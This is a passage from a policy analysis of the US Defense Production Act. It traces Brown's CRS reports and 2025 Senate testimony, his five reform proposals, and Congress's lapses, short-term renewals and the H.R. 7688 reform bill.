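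The risk register planned in the White House's 2026 resilience strategy could draw on the assessment that the law requires. But the strategy's rule against speculative scenarios is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement for a full list of threats, and a strategy cannot override a statute. Even if officials leave supervolcanoes and asteroids out of the register, they will still have to consider them for the next report to Congress, due in 2033. The ten-year interval between reports is reasonable for those hazards but far too long for AI.

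## The Defense Production Act, from research report to Senate testimony

Most of what people would need after a catastrophe, from medicine to power equipment, comes from private companies. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president direct and support those companies for national defense, which in US law now includes disaster response. Brown explained the act to Congress while at CRS and later recommended changes to it on behalf of Global Shield.

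Congress passed the act in September 1950, about ten weeks after North Korea invaded South Korea. It originally had seven titles, or parts, and let President Harry Truman ration consumer goods and fix wages and prices. Congress let four titles lapse in 1953. Titles I, III and VII remain, and most of their powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### What the three titles allow

Suppose a pandemic leaves hospitals needing 50,000 doses a week of a sedative for patients on ventilators. American manufacturers can make only 20,000, and they import a key ingredient.

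Under Title I, a manufacturer must, with limited exceptions, accept the government's priority orders and fill them before any other customer's. The government can extend that priority to the manufacturer's suppliers. Officials can also control how the doses are distributed, though they have rarely used that power. They could send the drug first to the hospitals with the sickest patients, but there would still be only 20,000 doses. Title I doesn't cover employment contracts, so officials could not use it to make nurses work, or to cap the drug's price unless Congress agreed.

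Title III lets the government pay for more supply. The government can lend manufacturers money, install equipment in their factories or promise to buy the drug for a set period, such as two years, so that a company's production line doesn't sit idle when the pandemic ends. It could also pay an American company to start making the ingredient. Before buying goods or equipment this way, the president must find that industry cannot otherwise meet the need in time and that the aid is the most cost-effective solution. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these conditions in a national emergency, but a new factory might still open too late.

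Title VII lets the government set up voluntary agreements, under which companies cooperate in a crisis with protection from antitrust and contract claims. Makers of a sedative, for example, could tell each other how much of an ingredient they had and agree on who would make what. Without the agreement, they could face prosecution for doing this. Title VII also lets the government demand information from companies and recruit a reserve of private-sector experts.

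Officials used similar methods against COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). They gave vaccine contracts priority and offered financial incentives to producers of medical supplies. FEMA made agreements with manufacturers and distributors to share information.

### Brown's reports for Congress

Starting in 2013, Brown wrote about the act with Daniel Else, a defense specialist at CRS, and later with Moshe Schwartz. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Brown and Else, 2014) traced how Congress had widened the term "national defense". Any major use of the act must serve national defense, so the definition determines how far the president's powers under it extend. In 1950 the definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense.

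Congress extended the Defense Production Act to emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and repair of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. The 1994 addition uses a definition from the Stafford Act, the disaster relief law, that covers preparing civilians for a hazard, handling the immediate emergency and restoring vital utilities. These additions made the Defense Production Act an all-hazards law, much like the preparedness policy Brown examined in 2011.

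The Pentagon was still by far the Act's biggest user. In a typical year it gave priority to more than 300,000 of its contracts, over a fifth of the total.

In September 2014 Congress renewed the act for five years. That October the Congressional Research Service published a follow-up, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014), with the same main title and much of the same text as the earlier report. The public copy omits the authors' names, but Brown probably worked on it too. It describes several uses of the act in disasters. FEMA used it to prioritize contracts for translators after Hurricane Sandy, and the Army Corps of Engineers used it to prioritize contracts for New Orleans's storm defenses.

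The October report also set out options for Congress:

- Require the president to report priority contracts above a certain value.
- Make agencies issue the rules they owed. Three of the six departments with Title I powers had still not issued theirs, more than four years after the deadline.
- Spread oversight across more committees, or re-create the joint committee that had supervised the act until 1977.
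- Assign particular powers to particular agencies, so that the president could not delegate them more widely.
- Change the definition of national defense. Adding cybersecurity would give the president more power, and removing space would take some away.

The report did not choose among them.

### Brown's argument to the Senate

Brown testified to the Senate Banking Committee on May 22, 2025. The committee is responsible for the act because much of the original law dealt with economic policy. He argued that catastrophe plans depend on the act, that those plans expect too much of industry, and that oversight of the act has decayed. His written statement does not mention AI, although he had worked on it for years.

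Brown told senators that handling any worst case they could imagine would depend partly on the act. His examples were a major war, a pandemic that kills millions of Americans, a chemical or biological attack on a large city, and a catastrophic hurricane or earthquake. He said "all of our plans" for such events included its powers, but cited no particular plan. The response to COVID-19 is the best evidence for his claim, because two administrations with very different politics used the act. The uses listed in 2014 for disasters were much smaller, and the country would probably have managed without some of them.

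Some critics think the act already reaches too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties use it to subsidize favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a memo for the Hudson Institute think tank, Schadlow (2025) credits the act with filling gaps in specific emergencies but finds its longer-term results mixed.

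Recent energy spending supports the critics. President Joe Biden used the act for clean energy, and Trump used it for natural gas. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

These are reasons to limit the act to military needs, but that limit would also have kept both presidents from using the act during the pandemic. The energy projects are mostly Title III subsidies, which Congress could restrict while still letting FEMA put disaster orders first under Title I.

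Brown's claim about industry is the strongest of the three. He said agencies often plan to order whatever is missing and "hope the private sector can respond". As in the sedative example, an order cannot produce an ingredient that nobody has. Even the weapons industry, which regularly sells to the Pentagon, faces such shortages. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) listed rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the parts in shortest supply.

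The government's own capacity is also a problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA said it may not have had enough trained staff to manage the act during the pandemic, which may have confused other agencies.

Brown proposed that agencies plan with companies before a crisis. In his statement, he did not discuss the government's existing power to demand information from companies, which the Commerce Department uses to study whole industries. In 2014 the department had still not issued the regulations that the law requires for this power. With better use of this power, officials could learn how much of a drug each factory makes, but they would probably still need to work with the companies to learn how quickly production could increase.

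Brown said the executive branch's management of the act had "atrophied" since the end of the Cold War. Congress had tried to fix this in 2009 by creating the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials from across the government. No president ever appointed the executive director that the 2009 law called for. The committee combined its reports for 2011 and 2012, and by October 2014 CRS knew of no report for 2013.

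Congress deserves some of the blame. It stopped funding its own joint committee in 1977, well before the Cold War ended. In 2014 it dropped the requirement for an executive director and limited the new committee to Title I, so the committee no longer had to review the subsidies.

Those subsidies then grew sharply. Congress put an average of about $128 million a year into the act's main fund between fiscal 2010 and 2014. It has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. With so much more money involved, weak oversight matters much more now than it did when Brown was at CRS.

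### The five proposals

Brown made five proposals, all on subjects that CRS had covered in 2014.

| Subject | CRS in 2014 | Brown in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Congress could extend, expand, restrict or clarify the act | Renew it by September 30, 2025, and modernize it |
| Voluntary agreements | Only two existed, both for shipping, under rules from 1981 | Make them simpler to set up and use them much more |
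| National Defense Executive Reserve | No active units; Congress could abolish the authority for it | Redesign it and order key agencies to create new units |
| Defense Production Act Committee | Often late with its reports; Congress could hold hearings | Restore its original role, with senior leaders and enough resources |
| Information about uses | Congress could ask to hear about contracts above a set value | Keep a secure registry of every use |

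The biggest change concerns the National Defense Executive Reserve, a Cold War pool of private-sector experts trained to serve in government during an emergency. In 2014 CRS used it as an example of a power that Congress could eliminate. By 2025 Brown wanted to bring it back because threats had become more technically complex. The two positions are compatible, since Congress can either eliminate or revive an unused power.

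A new reserve would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. A drug company executive who joins the government in a pandemic may know which factories could make the sedative, but may also steer orders toward a former employer. Brown called for "revised policy guidelines" but did not say what they should contain.

He also left out the 2014 options of narrowing the president's powers, re-creating the joint committee and giving other committees a share of the oversight. Sharing oversight would have taken some authority from the Banking Committee, which he was addressing.

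Simplifying voluntary agreements raises an antitrust problem. Manufacturers who know each other's stocks and production plans can fill gaps faster, but they can also hold back supply or divide up customers. The current process guards against this by requiring the president to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, consult the industry and approve the agreement. It also limits companies' legal protection to what they do under the agreement.

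Each of those steps takes time, and Brown did not say which he would remove. Agencies could avoid much of the delay by making agreements before a crisis, as the Transportation Department does with shipping companies. It keeps standing agreements with them and invites new members every year. Advance agreements also leave time to check for abuse, so Brown's case for using more agreements is stronger than his case for simplifying them.

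With 300,000 military orders a year, the registry would gain more than 800 entries a day, most of them routine. Reporting only large contracts, as CRS suggested in 2014, would give Congress a shorter list but might miss a small order for a part that a whole program depends on. A full list could also show an adversary where American supplies are short, which is presumably why Brown wanted the registry to be secure.

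### The act's renewal

Congress missed the September 2025 deadline, and most of the act lapsed until November. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, federal agencies could not issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones during the lapse. Contracts that already had priority stayed in force. Brown had warned that missing the deadline would dangerously undermine preparedness. The lapse was too short to test this warning, and no catastrophe on the scale he described occurred during it.

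The voluntary agreement authority did not lapse. It is one of four provisions that do not expire with the rest of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress can simplify it at any time, but the renewal deadline puts no pressure on members to do so.

Congress then renewed the act in short steps:

- In November 2025, it extended the act to January 30, 2026.
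- In December 2025, it used the annual defense authorization act to extend it to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.
- In September 2026, it passed a temporary spending law that funds the government through December 11. President Trump signed it on September 2, by the dates in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared in August also extended the act, apparently to the same date.

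A more ambitious bill was meanwhile moving through the House. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the House of Representatives' *H.R. 7688* (2026) in February. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. It would renew the act until September 2031 and adopt much of what Brown had proposed:

- **Executive reserve:** People with "unique expertise" could volunteer, train and work temporarily for the government in an emergency.
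- **Defense Production Act Committee:** The committee would again cover subsidies as well as priority orders. The national security adviser would chair it, and the White House budget director would run it. A new subcommittee would study emerging technologies, including AI.
- **Registry:** The committee's executive director would build a dashboard of all actions that agencies take under the act.

The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill does not list simpler voluntary agreements among the main changes. But Trump moved toward using voluntary agreements more under the existing law. In a memo dated June 11, 2026, he found that munitions shortages might pose a direct threat to national defense, the finding a president must make before consulting companies about an agreement.

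The bill's overlap with Brown's proposals does not show that he influenced it, because CRS had been describing problems with the committee and the reserve for more than a decade. The sponsors also went beyond his proposals by adding public health emergencies to the definition of national defense and barring the government from using the act to acquire 15% or more of a company.

They would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Most of Brown's worst-case scenarios would probably qualify, but the limit might cause more trouble for the Pentagon's routine orders, which account for most uses of the act.

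In June, Davidson proposed adding the reforms to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, and nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that on December 7, four days before the temporary law was due to expire, Congress still had no funding deal and members were waiting for the text of the defense bill. Of Brown's five proposals, Congress had enacted only the renewal, without the reforms he wanted to go with it.
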